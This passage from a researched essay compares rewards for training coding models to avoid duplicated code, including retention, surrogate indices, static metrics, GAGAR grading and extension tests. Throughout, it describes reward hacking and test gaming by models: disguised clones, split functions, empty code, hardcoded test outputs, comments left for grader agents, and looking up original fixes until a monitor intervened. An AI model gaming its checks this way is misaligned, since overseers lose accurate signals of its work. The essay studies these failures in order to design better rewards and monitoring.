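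But a lack of reasons to avoid duplication doesn't necessarily lead a model to duplicate. Models that reused more code also passed more tests, with DeepSeek-v4.1-flash best on both measures and Qwen3.7-plus worst. If reusing reliable functions helped a model pass, training on tests would encourage reuse. But more capable models might just be better at both. Measuring reuse at several points during test-only training would show whether the reward encourages reuse or duplication.

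Cursor Tab and Qoder NEXT are the only models that companies clearly train on acceptances, and these tests included neither. Many models with no known acceptance training duplicated code, so duplication probably doesn't require such training, though the training could still make it worse.

Composer 2 is the closest thing to a test case, because Cursor trains its Composer models partly on users' reactions. Of its lines, 10.8% are cloned, compared with 9.3% for Opus 4.7 and 11.9% for GLM 5.1, so it doesn't stand out among models of its generation. But these models differ in size, training data and much else, and Cursor also rewards Composer 2 for succinct code. The comparison therefore can't show whether rewarding acceptance increases duplication.

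To separate the causes, a company could train one version of a model with RL on acceptances and another with RL on tests, and leave a third without further RL. It would then ask each version for code that an existing helper provides, listing the helper in the prompt so that failure to find it can't explain duplication. During acceptance training, the helper's file would be open on the developer's screen in half of the trials and closed in the rest.

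If the version trained on acceptances copied more than the other two, and mainly where developers couldn't see the helper, the acceptance reward would be the likely cause. If the version trained on tests copied just as much, the cause would more likely be that neither reward penalises duplication. If all three copied equally, the copying would have come from earlier training, and changing the acceptance reward would at best help correct it.

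## Would waiting to see whether code survives give a better reward?

Waiting would catch many suggestions that developers accept and soon regret. It wouldn't reliably catch duplication, because a copy that everybody has forgotten also survives.

### What each waiting time catches

| Wait | What the company would measure | Mistakes it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Accepted characters still in the file | Code that the developer accepted only to read it properly |
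| An hour or a session | An agent's edits still in the codebase | Misunderstood requests and failed tests |
| Two weeks | Lines that nobody has changed or deleted | Problems that show up in review or soon after release |
| Months | The same lines, followed for longer | Slow-appearing bugs and designs that don't suit later features |

GitHub already counts retained characters. Cursor tests changes to its agent software partly by measuring "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code changes that remain after fixed intervals.

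Even a short wait corrects a flaw in acceptance, which ignores later edits. The Microsoft programmers described earlier went on to edit more than half of the suggestions they had accepted before checking them, and a reward for retention would reflect at least some of those edits. But long suggestions would still have an advantage. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the 400-character copy had an expected 180 accepted characters and the 40-character call had 24. If developers keep the whole call, the copy still scores higher unless they delete more than about 87% of its accepted characters.

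*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) treats the average number of characters a model inserts as relevant to "ARC", which probably stands for accepted and retained characters. The training it describes penalises suggestions that repeat the code just before the insertion point, but that penalty would not apply to a helper copied from another file.

Measuring survival after two weeks would miss about two thirds or more of the changes that *Will It Survive?* found by the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge. By then, later commits had changed 34.5% of people's lines, 38.0% of Devin's and 24.1% of those from agents under closer supervision. Within 14 days of a merge, the shares were 9.6%, 12.0% and 8.3%.

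However, only 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code fixed bugs, while 38.3% added features or made other improvements. The figures for human code were similar. A reward that penalised every change would therefore mostly penalise normal development. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers classified commits by keywords in the commit messages. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by the same team, found that keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while language models scored 0.69 to 0.72.

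A high survival rate can also hide bugs. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories for 13 months. By the end, 75.8% of the lines written by agents had survived, compared with 65.6% of those written by people, so a simple retention score would favour the agents. But the agents' lines were newer on average, and a comparison within projects found no significant difference in how soon agents' and people's lines changed. Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate, and within 180 days they had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

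It is still unclear whether agents' code has more bugs. The earlier comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggested that it doesn't. *Revisiting* applied Xia and Miller's design to its own data and found that the result for repairs depended on how it classified commits.

### The forgotten copy gets full marks

Suppose the online shop's German supplier arrives after three months this time. A developer notices a wrong invoice, spends 15 minutes repairing `parse_amount` and misses the copy in `orders.py`. Nobody finds the copy until month nine, when repairing it and correcting the invoices takes 20 hours. If `orders.py` calls `parse_amount` instead of using a copy, the first repair fixes the import too.

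| Measure | Copy in `orders.py` | Call in `orders.py` | Helper in `money.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged after six months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bug fixes by month six | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed matching changes by month six | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair work by month six | None | None | 15 minutes |
| Repair work by month nine | 20 hours | None | 15 minutes |

A survival reward measured after six months has the same flaw as the earlier measures of clone stability. The copy and the call both get the full reward, and the helper gets none. Training on this reward wouldn't teach the model to prefer the call to the copy, and it would discourage the model from writing shared functions. Penalising bug fixes gives the same ranking, because nobody has found the bug in the copy yet.

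A useful helper is also more likely to change because more features depend on it. Suppose each feature that uses a piece of code has a 5% chance per month of requiring a change to it. Over six months, code that serves one feature has a 26% chance of changing, while a helper that serves ten has a 95% chance.

Survival may depend more on where the code is than on how good it is. *Will It Survive?* tried to predict which files edited by agents would change again. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple model based on each file's size and recent changes scored 0.78, while models based on the text of the code scored about 0.70. A code model trained on survival could raise its reward by putting new code in files that rarely change, for example by writing a second helper instead of extending a shared module that changes often.

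Agents can also influence their own scores when they maintain agent-written code. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the changes that ended the survival of agent-written lines. An agent rewarded for retention could therefore score better by leaving its old code alone and adding new code next to it. This is plausible because Composer has already learned to avoid edits that might bring a penalty.

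Retention is also a weaker measure of quality when people don't read the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some of them may read the code later, but an edit can easily last an hour if nobody looks at it.

### Better signals are harder to collect

By month six, the missed matching change is the only measure in the table that distinguishes the copy. To use it, a company would record which existing code resembles each accepted suggestion. When somebody later changed one of the two, the company would check whether the other got a matching change within, say, two weeks.

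However, many copies are meant to diverge. In the study by Juergens and colleagues, penalising every group of clones with differences would have been wrong about 85% of the time. A model could also avoid the penalty by writing the same logic in a form the detector doesn't match, which would make the copy harder for people to find too.

Later bug fixes are a more direct sign of harm, but a company has to trace each fix to the suggestion that caused the bug. The standard method, SZZ, finds the commits that last changed the lines a fix altered. *Revisiting* cites research in which switching only the algorithm for comparing file versions changed SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. It also cites a study of five projects in which a third of bug reports were mislabeled, so some commits counted as bug fixes made other kinds of changes.

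The effort needed for the next change would measure maintainability better than survival or bug counts. In the shop, though, the developer who forgot the copy finished the repair as quickly as one who had no copy to update, and the extra 20 hours appeared only in month nine. Effort also depends on who makes the change and how difficult it is, so the company would need to compare similar changes by similar developers.

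### The result arrives hundreds of versions late

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. At that rate, an outcome measured after 90 days would apply to a version up to 432 releases old, and one measured after 180 days would apply to a version up to 864 releases old.

Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make training harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. In theory, a company can correct for the age of the data by giving each old suggestion the weight

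*w* = *π*_now(*a* | *s*) ÷ *π*_then(*a* | *s*)

The weight on an old suggestion is the probability that the current model would write suggestion *a* in situation *s*, divided by the probability under the old model. For long suggestions, the weights quickly become extreme. If the current model makes each token of a 200-token suggestion 2% more likely, the weight is about 52 (1.02²⁰⁰), compared with about 0.02 if each token is 2% less likely. A few old suggestions would then dominate the training.

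Random noise is less of an obstacle for a large company. In Xia and Miller's study, bug fixes changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. If two versions of a model differed by that much, about 3,000 independent lines from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lines from one project aren't independent, so the company would need more than that, but still few compared with the daily traffic of Cursor's Tab model.

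Bias is a bigger problem because more data doesn't remove it. Xia and Miller estimated the difference between agents' and people's code separately in each of 177 projects, and attributed almost all the variation in these estimates to real differences between projects. They probably overstate this, because the estimates treat lines from the same project as independent. Still, six project characteristics, including technical debt and the share of changes merged without review, explained only 6% of the variation. The same suggestion could score well in one project and badly in another for reasons that are hard to adjust for.

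Randomly assigning users to model versions would balance these differences when a company compares the versions, but it wouldn't show which suggestion deserved credit. In an audit for *Will It Survive?*, agents had made all the substantive changes in only 67% of 325 pull requests attributed to them. People had made some of the changes in another 22% and all of them in 6%. Credit for a single inline suggestion would be even less clear if the developer accepted it, renamed a variable and moved the code to another file.

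The measured survival rate also depends on whether it counts lines or pull requests. *Will It Survive?* gives the example of 100 pull requests, one with 10,000 lines that somebody soon reformats and 99 with ten lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

Such choices can decide which agent looks better. *Revisiting* compared Devin's code with people's across repositories in 22 ways, and Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of them. Only three of the 22 comparisons still showed this after the paper allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together, and none did when it compared code within repositories.

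### Predicting the later cost

A company could avoid most of the wait by predicting the long-term outcome from early measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe how to combine several early measures into one prediction. For a code assistant, it would work like this:

1. Take old suggestions that have a known maintenance cost, and fit a model that predicts the cost from early measures, such as edits in the first week.
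2. Give a new version of the assistant to a random group of users and the current version to another. Record only the early measures.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the later cost in each group, and compare the averages.

If the fitted model is linear, the predicted effect on later cost is

*γ*₁*τ*₁ + *γ*₂*τ*₂ + …

where *τ*ⱼ is the new version's effect on an early measure and *γ*ⱼ is the weight of that measure. Suppose each early edit predicts half an hour of later work and each duplicated function predicts three hours. The new version causes 0.2 fewer early edits per task but 0.1 more duplicated functions. The predicted effect is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 3 × 0.1 = 0.2 extra hours per task. With early edits alone and the same weight, the index would wrongly predict a saving of 0.1 hours.

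That mistake violates surrogacy, the method's most demanding assumption, which is that the early measures capture every way the new version affects the later cost. The method also assumes that users are comparable across the two groups, which random assignment ensures, and that the early measures predict the later cost in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait increases clicks without making anyone want the product.

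They tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which had randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients to training or a control group in the 1980s. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. With weights learned from three other locations, the index predicted 6.1 points from the first six quarters of data. Assuming that the average effect in those quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points. But an index based on only the first quarter predicted 1.1 points, so even this method needed more than a year of data.

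Online companies have had reasonable success with predictions over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to predict results at 63 days. The conclusions were about 95% consistent with those from the actual 63-day results, but the predictions identified only 79% or 65% of the changes worth launching, depending on the comparison.

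*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose a policy, which is closer to training a model. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the real effect. A policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. Changes to content quality are one exception. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Duplicated code could plausibly follow this pattern, since it saves time at first but may slow later work.

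The experts also expected bias in indices built from past behaviour, and concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured cause of both early and late outcomes can make an index overestimate the long-term effect. For example, careful developers may edit suggestions early and also remember to repair every copy. Early edits would then predict fewer missed repairs, even though an assistant whose suggestions needed more early edits wouldn't reduce missed repairs.

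No one seems to have published a surrogate index for the maintenance cost of AI-written code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes rewards for fixing reported issues that are based on tests, similarity to a known solution, retrieval and learned preferences, none of which requires months of waiting.

An index would probably be safer as a release test than as a reward. RL could raise the score without improving the code, for example by training the model to write code that developers don't edit in the first week because they can't understand it. Early edits would then no longer predict later costs in the same way, so the company would have to keep measuring long-term costs and refitting the index.

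### Rating code after a simulated future

Liang and co-authors tried another way to avoid waiting, in which a language model simulates the consequences before anyone rates the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested it on chatbots that give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, training works as follows:

1. The chatbot answers a simulated customer's questions about three products.
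2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. Another language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted.
4. The evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing the outcome, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

With immediate ratings, the chatbot can score well by making the customer too optimistic about the product. If ratings are instead based on the simulated outcome, false promises no longer help, because that outcome doesn't depend on what the customer believes about the product. Liang and colleagues argue that this is true even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

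The researchers tested two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with hindsight, on 200 people, half with each. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-ratings chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight chatbot. After people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, respectively. Regret rates were 64% for the immediate-ratings chatbot and 23% for the hindsight chatbot. The researchers also scored each purchase from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing. The average score was −0.16 with the immediate-ratings chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot.

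This is good evidence that people can be equally happy with good and bad advice until they see what happens. The hidden fact was simple, however, and participants chose from prepared questions and answers. Liang and colleagues didn't test code, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to use their method on it.

For the online shop, a simulated future might add a German supplier. An agent would then update the code, and the evaluator would compare the results for the version with copied code and the version that calls the shared function. Part of this test could be real rather than simulated, because the shop can run the changed program and check every import. But if nobody thinks to check the price import, a copy missed in the update will again get the full score.

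The argument about false promises also doesn't fully apply to code. A television's resolution stays the same whatever the chatbot says about it, but a simulator has to use the model's code to predict how that code will behave. Hiding the model's explanation from the simulator would remove one way to mislead it. The model could still learn to write code whose problems the simulated changes don't reveal.

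An agent may use millions of tokens on one realistic change, so a company could simulate later changes to only a tiny sample of its suggestions. The choice of changes also affects which code scores higher. If every simulated change applied to all the copies, training would favour shared code even where the shop will later need the copies to behave differently, and the model could end up writing the version of `parse_amount` with three options.

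## Can reuse and ease of later change be rewarded directly?

A company could score code for reuse or ease of change during training, instead of waiting to see what happens to it. Some researchers already train models on static checks or on another model's judgement of quality, and the code improves by those measures. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether such training makes a model's code easier to change later.

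### Counting clones, calls and complexity

Static measures take the least compute because they don't require running the code. For example, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) converts the score from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style, into a reward between 0 and 1. The model can learn more from this reward than from a pass-or-fail check of whether the code parses.

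A company could penalise each new clone or reward calls to existing helpers. Ma and colleagues already detect such calls by analysing the code's syntax tree, but their method relies on a reference solution, which most real requests don't have.

The best evidence on static rewards comes from *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies and then reports new experiments. In one experiment, Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with RL, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no findings from three analysis tools. Each model then attempted every task four times, and Kadam used a ranking based on the same tools to choose the best attempt. The trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than the untrained models' code, which was chosen with the same ranking.

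Other measures changed little. The fall in complexity was within the margin of error for both models, and so was the change in people's ratings of the code. A language-model judge rated one of the trained models slightly higher, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The RL training evidently taught the models to avoid the problems the tools report, which isn't the same as writing code that people find easier to maintain. Most of the tasks were single functions, so the results don't show whether this kind of reward affects reuse.

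Static rewards are also easy to game. Kadam describes an RL project in which a model trained on quality alone learned to write empty code or comments. An empty file contains no clones either, so any penalty for duplication should apply only to code that passes its tests. That requirement still leaves the model several ways to avoid the penalty:

- It could write a Type 4 clone, which does the same job in different words.
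- It could split the copied logic into pieces too short for the clone detector.
- If the penalty depends on the share of duplicated lines, it could add unnecessary code that isn't duplicated.

A bonus for calling helpers is no safer. This code calls `parse_amount` and passes the tests, but it ignores the result and repeats the logic:

```python
parse_amount(row["price"])
price = Decimal(row["price"].replace(",", ""))
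```

Jackson and colleagues give another example, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. The erosion score in SlopCodeBench could be gamed this way because it counts only functions with a complexity above 10. In the earlier example of that score, one function with a complexity of 12 produced an erosion of 0.67. Splitting that function in half would reduce the score to zero, even if nobody could understand either half without reading the other.

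Even if models don't game it, complexity may be a poor guide to how hard code is to change. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, it didn't predict whether human or agent code was the better starting point. But the 95% interval for cyclomatic complexity's odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 1.61, where 1 means no relationship, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

A company may not need to train on static measures. It could instead generate several solutions, discard those that fail the tests and keep the one with the fewest problems. Kadam compared this method with 66 published techniques for improving code, and only one technique did significantly better at its own main goal, which is no more than would be expected by chance. Choosing the solution with the fewest duplicates could work similarly if at least one solution reuses the helper.

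### How GAGAR grades solutions that pass

Rewards based only on tests are the same for a solution that calls `parse_amount` and one that copies it. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe a method called GAGAR that distinguishes between passing solutions. They developed it at Xiaomi and used it to train the company's MiMo models. It works as follows:

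1. The model attempts the same task 16 times, and tests determine which attempts pass. The method skips tasks on which all attempts pass or all fail.
2. Another model, the grader, receives the repository and all the attempts, including the steps the agent took and the test results. It can read files and run its own checks, and it has to cite evidence for any criticism. If a solution relied on a leaked answer, it counts as a failure.
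3. The grader scores each passing solution from 1 to 5 on five criteria. These are the choice of approach (30% of the total), precision (25%), making only necessary changes (20%), avoiding side effects (15%) and consistency with the codebase (10%).
4. The scores place each solution in one of three tiers. The top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion and no serious problems. The bottom tier includes solutions written specifically to satisfy the tests and rewrites that nobody requested.
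5. Each solution receives a factor *f*. This is 1 for the best in the top tier, 0.9 for the others in that tier, between 0.4 and 0.85 in the middle tier, and 0.2 in the bottom tier.
6. Training uses these factors to move credit from worse solutions to better ones.

The credit in the last step is called an advantage, which is an attempt's reward minus the average reward for the task. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, every passing solution starts with an advantage of 1 − *R̄*, where *R̄* is the share of attempts that passed. GAGAR changes this to

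*A*ᵢ = (1 − *R̄*) × *f*ᵢ ÷ *f̄*

where *f̄* is the average factor of the passing solutions. Failed attempts keep their advantage of −*R̄*.

Suppose the model makes only six attempts at the online shop's price import, and three pass. One calls the helper and goes in the top tier. Another copies the helper's code, scores 3 for consistency and goes in the middle tier. The third detects the test data and returns the prices the test expects, so it goes in the bottom tier.

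| Passing solution | Factor | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage with GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `parse_amount` | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Copies `parse_amount` | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Returns the expected prices | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The successful attempts' advantages still add up to 1.5. If GAGAR only multiplied each advantage by its factor, that total would fall to about 1.0, while the failed attempts' total would stay at −1.5. Training would then push the model away from failures more strongly than toward successes.

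Dong and colleagues tested that version, and it made training less stable. Over 30 training steps, the average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens. When they kept the total constant, it grew from 46,500 to 69,900. At step 28, the version without the correction solved 56.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and the full method solved 62.2%.

### Did GAGAR improve the code?

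The researchers also compared GAGAR with training on tests alone, starting from the same model. At step 28, the model trained only on tests solved 50.2% of DeepSWE tasks, 12 percentage points below GAGAR. But it had scored 58.5% eight steps earlier, and the researchers stopped the run because the score was falling so quickly. The comparison is therefore better evidence of GAGAR's stability than of how good a model can become with tests alone. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, training on tests alone levelled off at about 59%, while GAGAR reached 62.5% with more training.

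Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade the quality of solutions to 30 tasks, with the training method hidden. GAGAR's solutions averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for training on tests alone, and were preferred in 69.8% of the comparisons between passing solutions. This is decent evidence that the trained model learned what the grader used in training rewarded, since a different model also rated its code higher.

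However, Claude Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the training grader. The clearest improvements were in precision, making only necessary changes and avoiding side effects. Reusing existing abstractions comes under consistency with the codebase, which has the smallest weight and wasn't among the clearest improvements. The researchers also didn't test whether the resulting code was easier to change.

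GAGAR can also reward copying. In the example above, the copy still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, though by less than the call. If every passing solution copied the helper, they could all receive the same factor, and each would keep its full advantage from the tests. The method can teach reuse only if some attempts already reuse code and the grader detects the difference.

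Extracting a shared function from `refunds.py` and `payroll.py` could be rated lower than copying. Under GAGAR's criteria, unrelated refactoring is a flaw, and an unrequested rewrite goes in the bottom tier. Developers reviewing a price import might well agree, because they didn't ask for changes to payroll. But a model trained this way would learn to leave existing duplicates in place.

### Graders and users have blind spots

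*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that a good reward for coding agents must be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user really wants, and be hard for a model to exploit. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover only part of what users want. Language-model judges can cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too slow and expensive for training.

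When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, judges given only the source code and screenshots scored longer code higher, so the models wrote more and more of it. The problem disappeared when the team used a judge that was given recordings of an automated browser clicking through the page, because extra code no longer raised the score. A grader that reads code for signs of maintainability could have the same weakness, for example if it treats long comments as a sign of good design.

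Graders also make ordinary mistakes. In another experiment, the team asked an agent to evaluate up to four whole programs and choose the best, defined as the one that passed the most tests. The agent sometimes judged the code without running it, fixed bugs before grading or excused failures. Better instructions raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%. Maintainability is probably harder to grade because there is usually no test result to check the grade against.

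Judges seem to vary a lot in how well they match people's ratings. Kadam cites a study in which a language model's readability scores barely correlated with people's (0.02), but in his own experiments the correlation with his ratings was 0.79. A company would have to check its own judge against people who know the codebase, ideally on examples where some solutions duplicate a helper and others call it.

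Random grading errors matter less than consistent ones because they can cancel out over many examples. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade unfinished attempts at programming tasks. The grades agreed with the final test results in only about 60% to 65% of comparisons between two attempts. Yet a model trained on the grades solved 51.6% of tasks, against 49.7% for one trained on test results, and used about half as many tokens in training. A grader that always overlooks duplicates in other files would be more harmful, because its errors would all push the model's training in the same wrong direction.

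Yao and colleagues also found that the language model chose sensible criteria but often gave them poor weights. Fitting the weights to test results raised agreement on new pairs from 66% to 73%. A company could fit GAGAR's weights to how much work later changes take, which would show whether consistency with the codebase should have a weight above 10%.

Another approach is to learn from what users say after the agent has finished. The Qwen team collected about 125,000 sessions in which senior engineers at Alibaba worked with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply by how the engineer seemed to feel about the assistant's previous answer. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

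The team trained a model to make answers that got positive reactions more likely, make those that got negative reactions less likely, and imitate those that got neutral reactions. Compared with training it to imitate every answer, this raised the share of solved tasks from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark.

Unlike a keypress, a reply can explain what was wrong. If an engineer writes "use `parse_amount` instead", the model can learn to prefer the helper. But an engineer who doesn't know about the helper will probably move on to the next request, which *The Verification Horizon* gives as an example of implicit approval. Most of the complaints with a recorded reason were about code that didn't work (56.6%) or misunderstood requests (21.1%). Training on replies can therefore correct the duplicates that users notice, but, like training on acceptance,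 it misses the rest.

### Rewarding code that survives a change request

An extension test measures ease of change more directly. After the model submits a solution, a second agent receives the code and a request the model never saw. The reward depends on whether the second agent succeeds and how much work that takes.

Patel and colleagues already built most of such a test to compare agent and human code, but they used it to evaluate agents, not to train them.

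Their later changes were real issues from existing projects. A company could similarly give the model an old version of a project, ask it to write a feature, and then request a change the developers later made. Cursor already trains agents to rebuild deleted features, so adding a second request seems feasible. But this works only for projects with a known history, not for code a user has just accepted.

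Averaged over four models, starting from agent code lowered success most on refactoring tasks (8.2 percentage points), followed by new features (6.3 points) and bug fixes (4.1 points), so refactoring tasks might be the most useful for training. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, each model tried each task only once from each starting version, and GPT-5 did slightly better on them when it started from agent code.

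An extension test would also reward qualities other than reuse, such as sound input checks and error handling. In that study, agents' changes to such code usually stayed in place, and the second agent rewrote the affected function in only 6.9% of the cases examined. A clone penalty would not detect flaws in these checks or error handling, but an extension test would penalise any that made later work fail.

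The main drawback is cost. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and eight pass. Trying one later change twice on each passing solution takes another 16 agent runs, which roughly doubles the work. Patel and colleagues limited each run to $3, so at that limit the extra runs would cost up to $48 per task.

The results are noisy as well. Suppose calling a helper instead of copying it raises the chance of a successful later change from 60% to 68%. A company would need about 560 attempts to change each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training can average over many tasks, so the signal could still be useful, but a couple of runs wouldn't reliably show which of two solutions is easier to change.

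Models could also game an extension test. If the later requests were predictable, a model could add features early so that the second agent had nothing left to do. Patel and colleagues had to exclude solutions that already fixed the later issue, and a company using the test as a reward should do the same. A model could also learn to write code that suits one agent, for example by leaving it instructions in comments. Using several agents for the second step would make this harder.

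Code that is easy for an agent to change may still be hard for people. If people will maintain the code, the company should check some results with people, though this would be slow and expensive. Patel and colleagues left human developers out of the second step because they would have needed to recruit too many.

### One reward for the money parser

These measures have different weaknesses, so a company could combine them. Suppose the shop's `parse_amount` is the longer version that handles several number formats. For a suggestion in `orders.py`, the reward could be

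*R* = *T* × (1 + *a* − *cd* + 0.5*x*)

- *T* is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.
- *a* is the chance that a developer accepts the code.
- *d* is 1 if a detector finds that the code reimplements an existing function, and *c* is the size of the penalty.
- *x* is the chance that an agent can later make a hidden change correctly.

Multiplying by *T* makes passing the tests a requirement, so neat code that doesn't work gets no reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* similarly recommends using tests as the main reward when the code can run, and preferences only for secondary goals. The 1 in the brackets ensures that working code always gets a higher reward than broken code, even with a duplication penalty.

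Half of the requests for the hidden change could require every import to handle a new format, and the other half could change the rule only for refunds. Tests would check every file that handles money. With both kinds of request, the model couldn't earn the full reward by always sharing code or always keeping it separate.

The values below are invented, and developers accept the copy slightly more often than the call.

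| Suggestion | Acceptance (*a*) | Duplicate detected (*d*) | Later change works (*x*) | Reward if *c* = 0.3 | Reward if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 65% | Yes | 40% | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| Disguised copy | 55% | No | 30% | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Call to the helper | 60% | No | 90% | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Helper with three new options | 40% | No | 50% | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Acceptance alone would favour the plain copy. With either penalty, the combined reward favours the call, mainly because of the extension test. The helper with three options does badly because developers often reject it and changing it for refunds can break something else.

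With the larger penalty, *c* = 0.3, however, a disguised copy gets a higher reward than a plain one, although it is harder to find and repair. If the model has no information about the helper, it can't write the call, so training would lead it to disguise its copies. With *c* = 0.1, the plain copy gets the higher reward. In this example, disguising the copy lowers the reward by 0.10 through acceptance and 0.05 through the extension test, so the penalty has to stay below 0.15 for the plain copy to score higher.

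A small penalty for duplication is enough here because it mostly breaks ties. The extension test gives the call a lead of 0.25 over the plain copy, which outweighs the copy's advantage in acceptance. Without the extension test, the call would beat the plain copy only if the penalty were above 0.05, and a penalty above 0.10 would make the disguised copy score higher than the plain one. The right range would be narrow and different for every helper.

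To save money, the company could run the extension test on a random tenth of tasks and give it ten times the weight on those tasks. The average reward for each suggestion would stay the same, and the extra cost would fall from about 100% to 10%. But the rewards would be noisier, and the larger weight would have little effect in training methods that divide rewards by their spread within a task.

Estimating *a* is another problem, because extension tests fit best in simulated projects, where no developer is present to accept anything. A company could train a model on its logs to predict acceptance, but the model would also miss the problems that developers overlook. GitHub's grader already scores similar qualities, such as relevance and style, without a developer. Whichever estimate the company uses, it shouldn't increase the reward with the number of characters accepted, because that would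 again favor long copies.

### Which measures to keep out of training

A company can't detect gaming with the measure that the model is learning to game. It should keep some measures out of the reward and check them regularly:

- **A different clone detector.** If training uses one that compares text, the check should look for similar behaviour, so that it can find disguised copies.
- **Reuse of known helpers.** In test repositories such as those in RepoReuse, the company knows which functions a good solution would call.
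- **New change requests.** These should come from projects that weren't part of training, and a different agent should carry them out.
- **Review by people who know the codebase.** They can say whether a function already existed and whether a new abstraction is useful.
- **Missed repairs in real projects.** This information arrives months late, but it is the harm that the other measures try to predict.

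The company should also check that these measures are independent of the training reward. In Kadam's experiments, the final count of maintainability issues included reports from tools that supplied the reward. That count fell by a third, while more independent measures hardly changed. Without those measures, the discrepancy would have been easy to miss. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of code quality other than the one they targeted.

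*The Verification Horizon* shows how misleading a training reward can become. When the Qwen team rewarded a model for passing tests, the pass rate sometimes kept rising while the share of tasks it solved honestly fell, because it used shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. The team added a monitor that penalised these shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved with a shortcut fell from 28.57% without the monitor to 0.56% with it. Honest solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

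The team had to keep updating the monitor because the model found new shortcuts as it improved. The same would probably happen with a penalty on duplication. If the model's measured clones fall but its reuse of known helpers doesn't rise, somebody should read a sample of its code before the penalty is increased. And if the company repeatedly uses the held-out measures to choose which version to release, it will gradually select versions that do well on those measures too, so it needs to replace some of the tasks from time to time.
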